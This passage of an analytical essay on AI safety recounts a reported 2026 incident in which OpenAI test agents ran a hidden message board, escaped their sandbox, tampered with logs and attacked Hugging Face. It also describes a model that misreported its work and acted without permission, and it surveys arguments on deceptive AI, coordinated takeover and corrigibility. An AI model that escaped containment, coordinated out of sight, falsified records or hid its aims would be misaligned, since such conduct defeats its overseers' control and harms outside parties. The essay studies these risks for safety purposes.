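| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym, but staff on call advised that they need not stop the run |
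| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

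Agents had left the first message on 12 May, 68 days before the final alert on 19 July. Staff first saw something wrong about 54 days before that alert. So most of the behaviour was seen, but nobody who understood it had stopped the tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. By the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even the final alert concerned what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems.

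Training also made the problem worse while the first signs went uncorrected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of a training run that had contributed to the main model. As the run went on, agents cheated in more elaborate ways, probed their surroundings more, and more often shared data they should not have. Some of this behaviour had earned them rewards.

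Testing single agents would probably not have predicted the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a tester who watches 300 agents has a 3% chance of seeing it, but the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does it is 86%. One such agent is enough, because the others can find the board and join. Agents also influenced one another's decisions. Some read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. Another recognised that it should not attack an outside company and stopped, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO".

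OpenAI had learned from deployment how to protect its customers, but it did not apply those lessons to these internal tests, where they would have helped. In a test it built afterwards, agents could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that surround its public products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, and it used them on most internal coding work but not on the original tests.

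### What it means that the harm came before release

Under iterative deployment, a developer limits risk by deciding who gets a model and when. OpenAI did not plan to give this model to anyone outside the company, and it still harmed another company. So both the chances to learn and the chances for something to go badly wrong begin before the first release. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

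Restricting the tests does not fully solve this. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators have to give it something to hack, and they learn most when the usual safeguards are off. The most informative tests of a dangerous ability are therefore among the riskier things a developer does with a model.

Agents can also tamper with the records of such tests, which researchers read to work out what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also found little sign that agents were trying to fool people rather than the automated grader.

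### Did OpenAI's changes hold?

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It began monitoring all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Responders have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

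When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so it was partly testing them on a case they had been tuned to catch. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run.

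A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's improved containment didn't stop it, but the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was about a thousand times faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to action. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed with the models cut off from the internet, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* gives the date as 1 October.

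Evidence about the agents' own behaviour is mixed. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target in the test OpenAI based on the incident, but in AISI's exercises it attacked outside software more often than its predecessor did.

No independent investigator has established whether the changes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope of their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the planned remedies. METR wants outside investigators to check after serious incidents whether a company's remedies address the cause, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI releases models often enough that the next one could be in use before such an inquiry ends. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might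 be the last one we get".

### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described both faults to the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model got worse in these ways even though lessons should be most likely to carry over in a step this small. The model that had reached the internet on 20 September was a different one.

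Staff found the faults in internal tests, before any customer had the model. OpenAI cancelled the release and said it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later, with alignment scores close to GPT-6 Astra's. If OpenAI built it on the same base model, the extra training reversed most of the decline in alignment but improved little on GPT-6 Astra.

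OpenAI's procedure worked better in this episode than in the other two. It showed that the company's alignment tests can fail a model and that the company will sometimes accept the result. But OpenAI found the model's faults through testing, not deployment, so the episode is better evidence for something like Anthropic's bumpers than for releasing models in steps. The procedure's success also depended on the faults appearing in the tests.

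Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason, which made the decision fairly easy. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers liked but that failed a test for something they would never notice.

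### From training pauses to safety cases

OpenAI changed its policy in the autumn with safety-case guidelines, published on 28 September, that set out who has to approve a reinforcement learning run and what can stop it. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. New evidence that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

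Several of the rules respond to specific failures from the summer. Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, track how often models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition above which development cannot continue. After a serious incident, they should run experiments to find what in training caused it, then publish what they learned. But the guidelines are OpenAI's own, and it was still putting them into practice when it published them. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

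In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to those later stages. A model now moves from research to internal use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. In research it has no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if it fails, it blocks all requests.

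OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm in the research stage, so it relies heavily on isolation. Once employees begin to use a model, it can reach more of the internet, along with Slack, code and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more on alignment. But most of the evidence for that alignment comes from a sandbox without internet access. The model therefore enters new conditions just as its good behaviour starts to matter more. Reviewers between the two stages have to judge how far the sandbox results carry over, and the long-horizon model showed that this judgement can be badly wrong.

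The new policy extends iterative deployment into training. OpenAI still gives a model a little access, watches what happens, corrects it and then gives it more, but it now starts before the model is finished training. The policy also departs from iterative deployment, because early releases were meant to inform the public and governments too, and they learn little from a review inside a company. More of the burden of proof also now falls on the team that wants to continue a training run.

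### Outside evaluators inside the company

Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz describes these agreements in detail. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models have tried to, and whether monitors would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks assessing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

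These projects could fill some of the gaps that the summer exposed. METR may find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed during the training run, the stage where the trouble began in May. But the evaluators have much less access than an employee. They cannot use Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and METR had asked for a broader study that included internal incidents.

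Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. That may be true, but Altman's pledge was stronger. The arrangement is useful as a first pilot, mostly for questions that OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders ask.

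### Caught in time, or patched too late?

On the hopeful reading, these failures came early enough to learn from. Hugging Face contained the attack, and its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It then accepted pauses, extra computing costs and a cancelled release. Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that AI does not seem likely to catch humanity badly off guard, because companies can't sell unreliable products.

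Commercial pressure gives a company reason to fix failures that customers or victims notice, but it works less well before anyone notices. The agents used the message board for nearly two months before OpenAI stopped the tests, and no customer could have complained because only OpenAI was running the model.

David Robinson draws the opposite lesson. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches before he quit. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his argument that a culture of sorting out problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own. He treats the Hugging Face attack as typical of the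 industry, and asks readers to imagine agents that lock up hospitals' computers as ransomware gangs do. He thinks new rules alone would not be enough. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with backup systems that stop one human error from becoming a disaster, and he wants a new science of controlling such agents. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

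The Hugging Face record supports Robinson's complaint about culture. A security tool worked on 27 June and responders understood much of what they saw, but the staff on call still let the run continue. In such a case, a nuclear plant is supposed to shut down unless someone can show that continuing is safe. OpenAI's automatic pauses and vetoes adopt the same principle, so the company has conceded part of Robinson's argument.

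His comparison is also weakened by the fact that careful industries learned from failures too. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, as engineers did with the Comet. These industries also knew what a backup system had to guard against. OpenAI's safeguards after July targeted a kind of failure it had already seen. Redundancy would protect it from a new kind only where the layers did not share a blind spot.

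On both readings, OpenAI found and corrected faults while people could still recover, but it did so late, after training had strengthened one of the faults and another company had been harmed. The readings differ on whether the next serious failure will leave as much time. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages and files, argued with one another in writing, and were only trying to get a better test score.

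### What developers lose by keeping models inside

If OpenAI holds back more models as it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it will avoid exposing the public to them, but it will learn less about how they fail. Employees mostly use a model for software and research, while the public would bring it problems that nobody at the company has thought of. Developers would also lose the chance to compare their forecasts with real use. OpenAI had to release the models and count what happened next before Williams and colleagues could show that their simulated conversations worked.

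Outsiders lose even more when developers keep models internal. Ordinary users exposed GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did. Independent researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't use, and Transluce may not publish its findings about OpenAI's internal-only models. The most capable models would then have been examined by the fewest people, even though their developers already used them for research.

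A company that doesn't release a model still needs to learn from its use, and OpenAI's long-horizon model shows that a company can learn something from internal use. It could learn some of what it misses by giving outside researchers supervised access to withheld models, or by publishing the failures it found in them. In July, OpenAI published the failures it had found in its long-horizon model, but by then the agents in its test environment had already attacked Hugging Face.

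## Why might iteration fail at the first critical try?

At the first critical try, developers would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker systems. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of that would still apply.

### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, set out the argument in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It goes roughly as follows:

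1. Developers have to train and test AI systems that are too weak to do irreversible harm, because a failed test of a stronger one could kill everyone.
2. At some point they will run a system that would succeed if it tried to take over.
3. That system's situation will differ from the tested ones in ways that affect its behaviour.
4. If the system is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it.
5. The alignment method therefore has to work the first time, across a gap that no test has covered.

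The book calls the two periods Before and After. Its online supplement, quoted in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares the problem to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could watch him and remove him. Bob might behave just as well with an army behind him, but the trial would not have tested that.

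In the edition of the essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky's examples of how a system could reach the dangerous level include hacking enough computers to build a smarter successor and manipulating its operators. He expects some alignment problems to appear only near that level, and others to return after an early patch has suppressed them. He guesses that deceiving the programmers is about the median problem in order of appearance, in which case about half of the problems would first appear after models had begun to hide them.

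*Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* clearly distinguishes the lack of a second try from the change in conditions. The argument that iteration might fail depends on both difficulties, because developers who could retry could get through a large change in conditions by trial and error, and one try would probably be enough if conditions stayed the same as in testing.

The argument that iteration could fail does not depend on a demanding standard of alignment. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, or perhaps in six months with a textbook from the future. He gives the example of a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades, although it passed training signals badly through many layers. Researchers later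 found that a simple function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, worked much better. He expects developers to reach the critical try before they have found the equivalent improvement in alignment.

None of this shows that failure is likely. Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker would die if it contained deadly poison. The drinker couldn't learn from that mistake, but has no reason to worry about it. One of Yudkowsky's critics observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A review in Lawfare finds the book's thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that the change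 in conditions matters.

### Why more cycles may not close the gap

To succeed at the critical try, an alignment method has to work on models that people can test, and whatever makes it work has to hold for the dangerous system too:

P(success) = P(works on testable models) × P(carries over, if it works there)

If these probabilities are 50% and 60%, the chance of success is 30%. Many more research cycles might raise the first probability to 99%, which would raise the chance of success to 59%. Even a perfect record on testable models would only raise it to 60%.

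To raise the second probability, researchers need to know why a method works, so they can judge whether the reason will still apply to a system with new abilities and options. The builders of the Hiroshima bomb had this kind of theory. The book's supplement concedes that researchers with a good theory of AI cognition could create test conditions in which a model thinks as it would during a real opportunity to take over. But the theory would have to be right about how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could check that beforehand.

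Cycles can help build such a theory. Researchers learn something about what carries over from one model to the next when they predict how the next model will fail and then check the prediction, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They learn much less about it from finding a patch that lowers today's failure rate, even if they run far more experiments.

### Wentworth's ways for iteration to fail

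In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the premise that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks humanity probably survives if this works for AI alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

In one of his examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as intended, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but the original request didn't call for that information. The inventor could have tested and improved the generator for years without discovering the danger, because the tests would have covered only its use as a generator.

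The table gives his main ways for iteration to fail and whether a longer series of cycles would cure each of them.

| How iteration fails | Example | Would more cycles cure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability rises suddenly | A new system is far beyond the last one tested | Only if they come from smaller steps between models |
| A model behaves well in order to deceive | It passes every test of behaviour | No, unless they produce better ways to examine its internals |
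| Developers train problems out of sight | A manager rewards programmers for fewer error messages, so their software fails silently | No, they could make it worse |
| Nobody knows what to look for | The fusion generator | Sometimes, if a small accident reveals the danger |
| Harm takes decades to appear | Leaded petrol | No, each cycle would have to last longer |
| People optimise what they can measure | Police reduce reported crime instead of crime | Only if people learn to measure what they actually want |

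Iteration works best on faults that appear soon and stay visible while developers train against them. Many faults in today's models are of this kind, which helps explain why iteration has worked as well as it has.

Wentworth is especially critical of reinforcement learning based on human ratings. This training fixes some problems, but it also favours outputs whose faults people overlook, even if the model isn't capable of deliberate deception. He thinks this makes a later catastrophe more likely to arrive without warning. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength is uncertain. OpenAI's anti-scheming training, for example, may have produced both real improvement and better concealment.

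Wentworth considers the objection that companies have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and this has not killed everyone. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century abilities. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that humanity can survive hidden problems until a person or system becomes powerful enough to wipe it out.

### Does there have to be one critical moment?

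Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Whether there is a single such moment depends on the type of advantage.

| Type of advantage | Who would have to seek power | Is there one critical moment? | How people might avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One agent | Yes, though people may not recognise it | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
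| Coordination | Several agents working together | Yes, even if no single agent could win | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents acting separately within a short time | More a period of vulnerability than a moment | Hard to avoid, because agents need not communicate |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents acting separately over a long time | Not necessarily, because people may be able to correct each failure | Notice and contain each agent before the next one acts |

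The AI agents that people rely on for defence could work together to overpower them. Developers could limit this by monitoring how agents communicate, but Carlsmith doubts that monitoring would work on highly superintelligent agents. OpenAI has already missed an improvised message board run by far weaker agents.

Agents can also seek power at the same time without a shared plan. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, or that one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in. Suppose people would lose control only if five particular agents all escaped in the same month, and each has a 1% chance of escaping that month. If the escapes are independent, the chance of losing control that month is 1 in 10 billion. If the agents are copies of one model that respond to the same event in the same way, the chance could be close to 1%.

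Whether iteration works depends heavily on the time between failures. If one agent escapes and another escapes six months later, researchers with a four-month research cycle could find and fix the fault in between. They could not if the escapes were a few days apart. Iteration therefore has the best chance of working when failures are correlated over the long term.

Even a single agent may not gain its advantage all at once. Carlsmith notes that a succession of systems might each have a better chance of taking over than the last. Suppose four models would have a 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% chance of success. If each model tried, people would have about a 41% chance of surviving all four attempts and would learn a great deal from them. But people would learn nothing about how a model would behave during a real attempt if each one waited for better odds.

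Developers may also begin a critical try without realizing it. Some safety cases rest on the claim that a model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. If that claim is wrong, safety already depends on the model's motives.

### What can researchers learn beforehand?

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts that developers have to get the critical try right, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often conflates having to get that try right with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Yudkowsky does say that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information", so the two men disagree about whether that information will be enough.

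Christiano argues that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. He uses the same argument to answer Yudkowsky's guess that half of the problems will appear after deception does. If researchers fail to solve deception, Christiano says, people die anyway and the later problems make no difference, but if they succeed, they can see those problems and work on them. This reply holds if there is time between solving deception and reaching dangerous capabilities. If both happen within one model generation, researchers may have no chance to study the problems that deception had been hiding.

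He also sees no need for a drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He doesn't expect AI systems to hide their full abilities while they wait for a chance to act, because training rewards impressive work and so would select against a system that held back. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can build molecular machines. But this argument is weaker for hidden aims, because a model that worked as well as it could and concealed only what it wanted would lose no reward.

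Yudkowsky's main precedent for a late breakdown is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and their motives still served that outcome after the arrival of farming, but stopped doing so during a later and much faster burst of technology that included contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. He suspects that people bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond it. Others point out that most people still want children of their own. Evolution is a single case with several plausible readings, so it is weak evidence about how AI training will turn out.

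Christiano concedes that the lack of a retry makes the institutional problem vastly harder, though he thinks it has a smaller effect on the scientific one. He argues that people usually resolve disputes about method by seeing what fails, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. The Hugging Face attack fits this view, since OpenAI's staff had useful evidence for weeks and didn't act on it.

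### A sequence of models that pass every test

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, rejects the division into Before and After and expects progressively larger failures instead. In his comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he describes a sequence of models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which researchers only have to generalise from the first n models to the next one. He thinks a model is unlikely to care only about taking over, identify with future models, and lie in wait for several generations. He expects that any tendency to pursue hidden aims would change gradually and become visible well before superintelligence.

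A defender of the book replies that even if failures progress continuously from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, people still have to generalise from the first kind to the second. Another participant adds that a system that can confidently take over has a reason to defect that weaker systems mostly lack.

Suppose developers build eight models, and the first seven pass their tests. Model 8 is the first that could seize control if it tried, so k = 8. Before any tests, a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that model 8 will have hidden aims and act on them.

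Models 1 to 4 are too clumsy to hide such aims reliably. If the aims appear in one of these models, the tests have an 80% chance of exposing them before model 5. Models 5 to 7 can hide them perfectly. Once the aims appear, every later model has them too, because the developers keep using similar training. Let s be the share of cases in which the aims first appear in models 1 to 4. A line of models with hidden aims then passes all seven rounds of tests with probability:

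L = 0.2s + (1 − s)

By Bayes' rule, the risk that remains after seven passes is:

0.4L / (0.4L + 0.6)

| Share of cases in which hidden aims appear early (s) | Risk after seven passes | Risk if the early tests caught 99% instead of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 29% | 25% |
| 10% | 38% | 38% |

If hidden aims usually appear early, as Barak expects, seven passes cut the risk by more than half, and better tests cut it much further. If they usually appear late, the passes hardly reduce the risk, even with better early tests.

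All the evidence about hidden aims comes from models 1 to 4. Passes by models 5, 6 and 7 could show that other faults, such as deleting files by accident, are rare, but they would look the same whether or not the models had hidden aims. Adding ten more models between 5 and 7 would make each step smaller without changing any number in the table. None of the seven results shows how a model behaves when it can seize control, because none of the seven models could.

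Real models would not divide so neatly. A model that expects its successor to have different aims might attempt a takeover even with a 10% chance of success, which would give people a warning. A model that is content for a later one to take over would have more reason to wait. Even when researchers catch some models, a remedy that works on those may not work on the ones they miss. As one participant in the discussion observes, models that cannot avoid detection may differ in important ways from those that can.

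The failures of 2026 give Barak some support. In the same discussion, an *AI 2027* author did not expect to see an AI system scheme against its developer, take over its data centre and do more before anyone caught it. OpenAI's agents did some of this in July, though only to get a better test score. The Hugging Face attack shows that serious misbehaviour can appear early and be clumsy, but it provides little evidence about when long-term hidden aims would appear.

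### Could researchers fake the opportunity?

Researchers could try to make a model believe that it can take over when it can't. In an example from another comment in the discussion, a misaligned model's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance is 23%. If nobody intervenes, it tries on day 23. If the developers make it overestimate its chance by five points, it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%.

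The developers would see an attempt before the model was ready, but at high risk. If they needed five such attempts to learn how to prevent another, they would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. A more convincing deception would be much safer. If it made the model overestimate its chance of success by 20 percentage points, the model would try on day 3, and the developers would have an 86% chance of surviving five attempts. In practice, they would not know the model's threshold, or whether it had one.

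The method works best on models that are easy to fool, but a critical system would probably be very good at recognising a test. Yudkowsky also expects that training against a mock takeover would produce narrow fixes that fail in a much smarter system. In MIRI's edition of his essay, he allows that provoking problems early could help, but researchers would have to foresee the dangerous ones, create them in the right form, and find solutions that still work later.

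Still, a simulation can provide strong evidence of danger. If a model tries to seize control in a test it believes is real, its developers have good reason to stop. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because the model may be aligned or may just not have believed the test was real.

### Clymer's chain of trusted models

Like Leike, Joshua Clymer argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), his reply to the book, he thinks an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is almost certain. In his most modest scenario, developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, and that system builds the next one.

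Many of the weaker agents could supervise the stronger one by working together to judge a single piece of its work. They could also train it on hard forecasting questions from the past, looking up the answers themselves but withholding them from it. If each system follows instructions in more situations than the one before, the last could be trustworthy even though the first was only partly so. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following".

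The first agents would only have to behave on research tasks similar to those they had trained on. They would not have to pass what he calls the "god emperor test", which a system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge when it had absolute power. He thinks most people would fail this test.

One objection is that many small changes still add up to a huge one. Clymer answers that the effort available for oversight grows as the systems that need it become more capable, so no step has to be much harder than the last. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about shared errors applies here too. The chain would also need time, and a commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* guessed that having three years to work on near-human systems would make a takeover about a third as likely.

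In his reply, Clymer also disputes that gaining the ability to take over puts a model in new conditions. He accepts that early systems in the chain could seize power, but argues that they would have to disobey instructions on a familiar kind of task, which is very different from being put in charge of an army and told to do what they think best. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the opportunity itself is the new condition. Which view is right depends on how the model makes decisions. If it has learned to follow instructions on that kind of task, it may do so whether or not it could take over. But a model that compares the consequences of all its options could choose differently once takeover is one of them, even though the task looks the same.

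One critic says that Clymer assumes what he needs to prove, because nobody knows how to build an agent that people can trust with a year of alignment research. At the time, Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Clymer replies that such an agent might learn either to scheme or to follow instructions, and asks why anyone would be confident that it would scheme. The critic compares this to being unsure of the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. That digit must be 0, because one of the numbers is 10. The comparison works only if someone can identify a similar reason why the agent must scheme. Yudkowsky thinks he has identified one, but Clymer doesn't see it.

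### Could iteration reach a corrigible system?

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Developers who had one could survive many other mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, since a machine sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches the machine off. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

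Max Harms asks in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) whether very careful developers could start with a partly corrigible system and gradually make it fully corrigible. His example is Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*. Yunna runs as thousands of copies, each roughly as capable as a very clever person. Its training rewards it for shutting down when told to and for reporting copies that suggest scheming. It thinks in readable language, and many specialists study its internals. Harms hopes such a system would help people look for its faults, which would counter some of the deception and problem-hiding that Wentworth describes.

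He goes through Wentworth's list and groups the dangers into three. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from sudden gains in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility means. If these are independent, the chance of success is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms presents this estimate as thinking aloud, and it is sensitive to his assumptions. If each danger were ten percentage points more likely, the chance of success would fall to about 5%. If the dangers tended to occur together, it could be as high as 30%, because a project that escaped one would be more likely to escape the others. His scenario also optimistically assumes that the person in charge is wise and cautious and that nobody is racing to get ahead. He still thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether the attempt would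 certainly fail.

Wentworth objects that training can reward outputs that make a system look as if it is searching its own mind for faults, but cannot directly reward the search. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. If a pupil keeps passing harder tests with no hidden help, the teacher can reasonably conclude that the pupil understands algebra. Wentworth answers that people who rely on such indirect evidence are usually not measuring what they think they are.

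The comparison with a pupil works better for ability than for motive. A pupil cannot solve a hard equation by pretending, but a capable system can pretend to want correction. Harms raises this objection and replies that behaviour still provides some evidence. He is right about systems that are bad at pretending. For systems that are better at it, he would have to rely more on studying their internals, as the Yunna scenario allows. Wentworth might accept that evidence if researchers understood the internals they were studying.

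### What evidence would change minds?

Barak asked whether any findings from current AI systems would change the minds of people who share Yudkowsky's view. One participant said his expectations would have changed substantially, though probably not his overall view, if models had near-zero failure rates on alignment tests within their abilities, or if humans fully understood how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. GPT-6 Astra's failure rates were still far from zero on some of OpenAI's tests. Another participant warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because researchers would then mistake any fall in the rate for progress.

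The two sides may not get a decisive result in time. In a similar disagreement, someone told Yudkowsky (2016) that they could at least agree the question was empirical. Yudkowsky mainly worried about whether anyone could test it before the critical stage.

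## How much would slowing development add?

Slowing development would give alignment researchers more time before AI reaches critical capabilities, but it would not give them evidence about models that do not yet exist. If a research cycle takes four months, a one-year delay adds three cycles. Between September and December 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several ways to slow down, or "pace the frontier". They described what a developer should show before going further, but none of them gave numbers for the capability limits, so nobody can calculate how much time those limits would add.

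### The proposals of late 2026

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the first proposal in September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently as agents. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argues, and could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities. He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

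*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two, capability thresholds and a waiting period after each big advance, would slow development directly. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

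Jakub Pachocki had meanwhile proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Better models help researchers find ideas that lower the loss, which produces better models. The worry, as explained by his OpenAI colleague Boaz Barak, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is that companies could race to repeat this cycle until they had models they could not monitor or control. A week later, OpenAI's statement on human control, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, went further. They want limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

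The table shows what each proposal would require. The details of Amodei's legislative plan come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo*.

| Proposal | When it applies | What a developer needs before going further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's checkpoints | A model reaches a set level of capability | Evidence of specific safety properties |
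| Amodei's waiting period | A company has trained a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it, before using the model to develop the next ones (safety work is exempt) |
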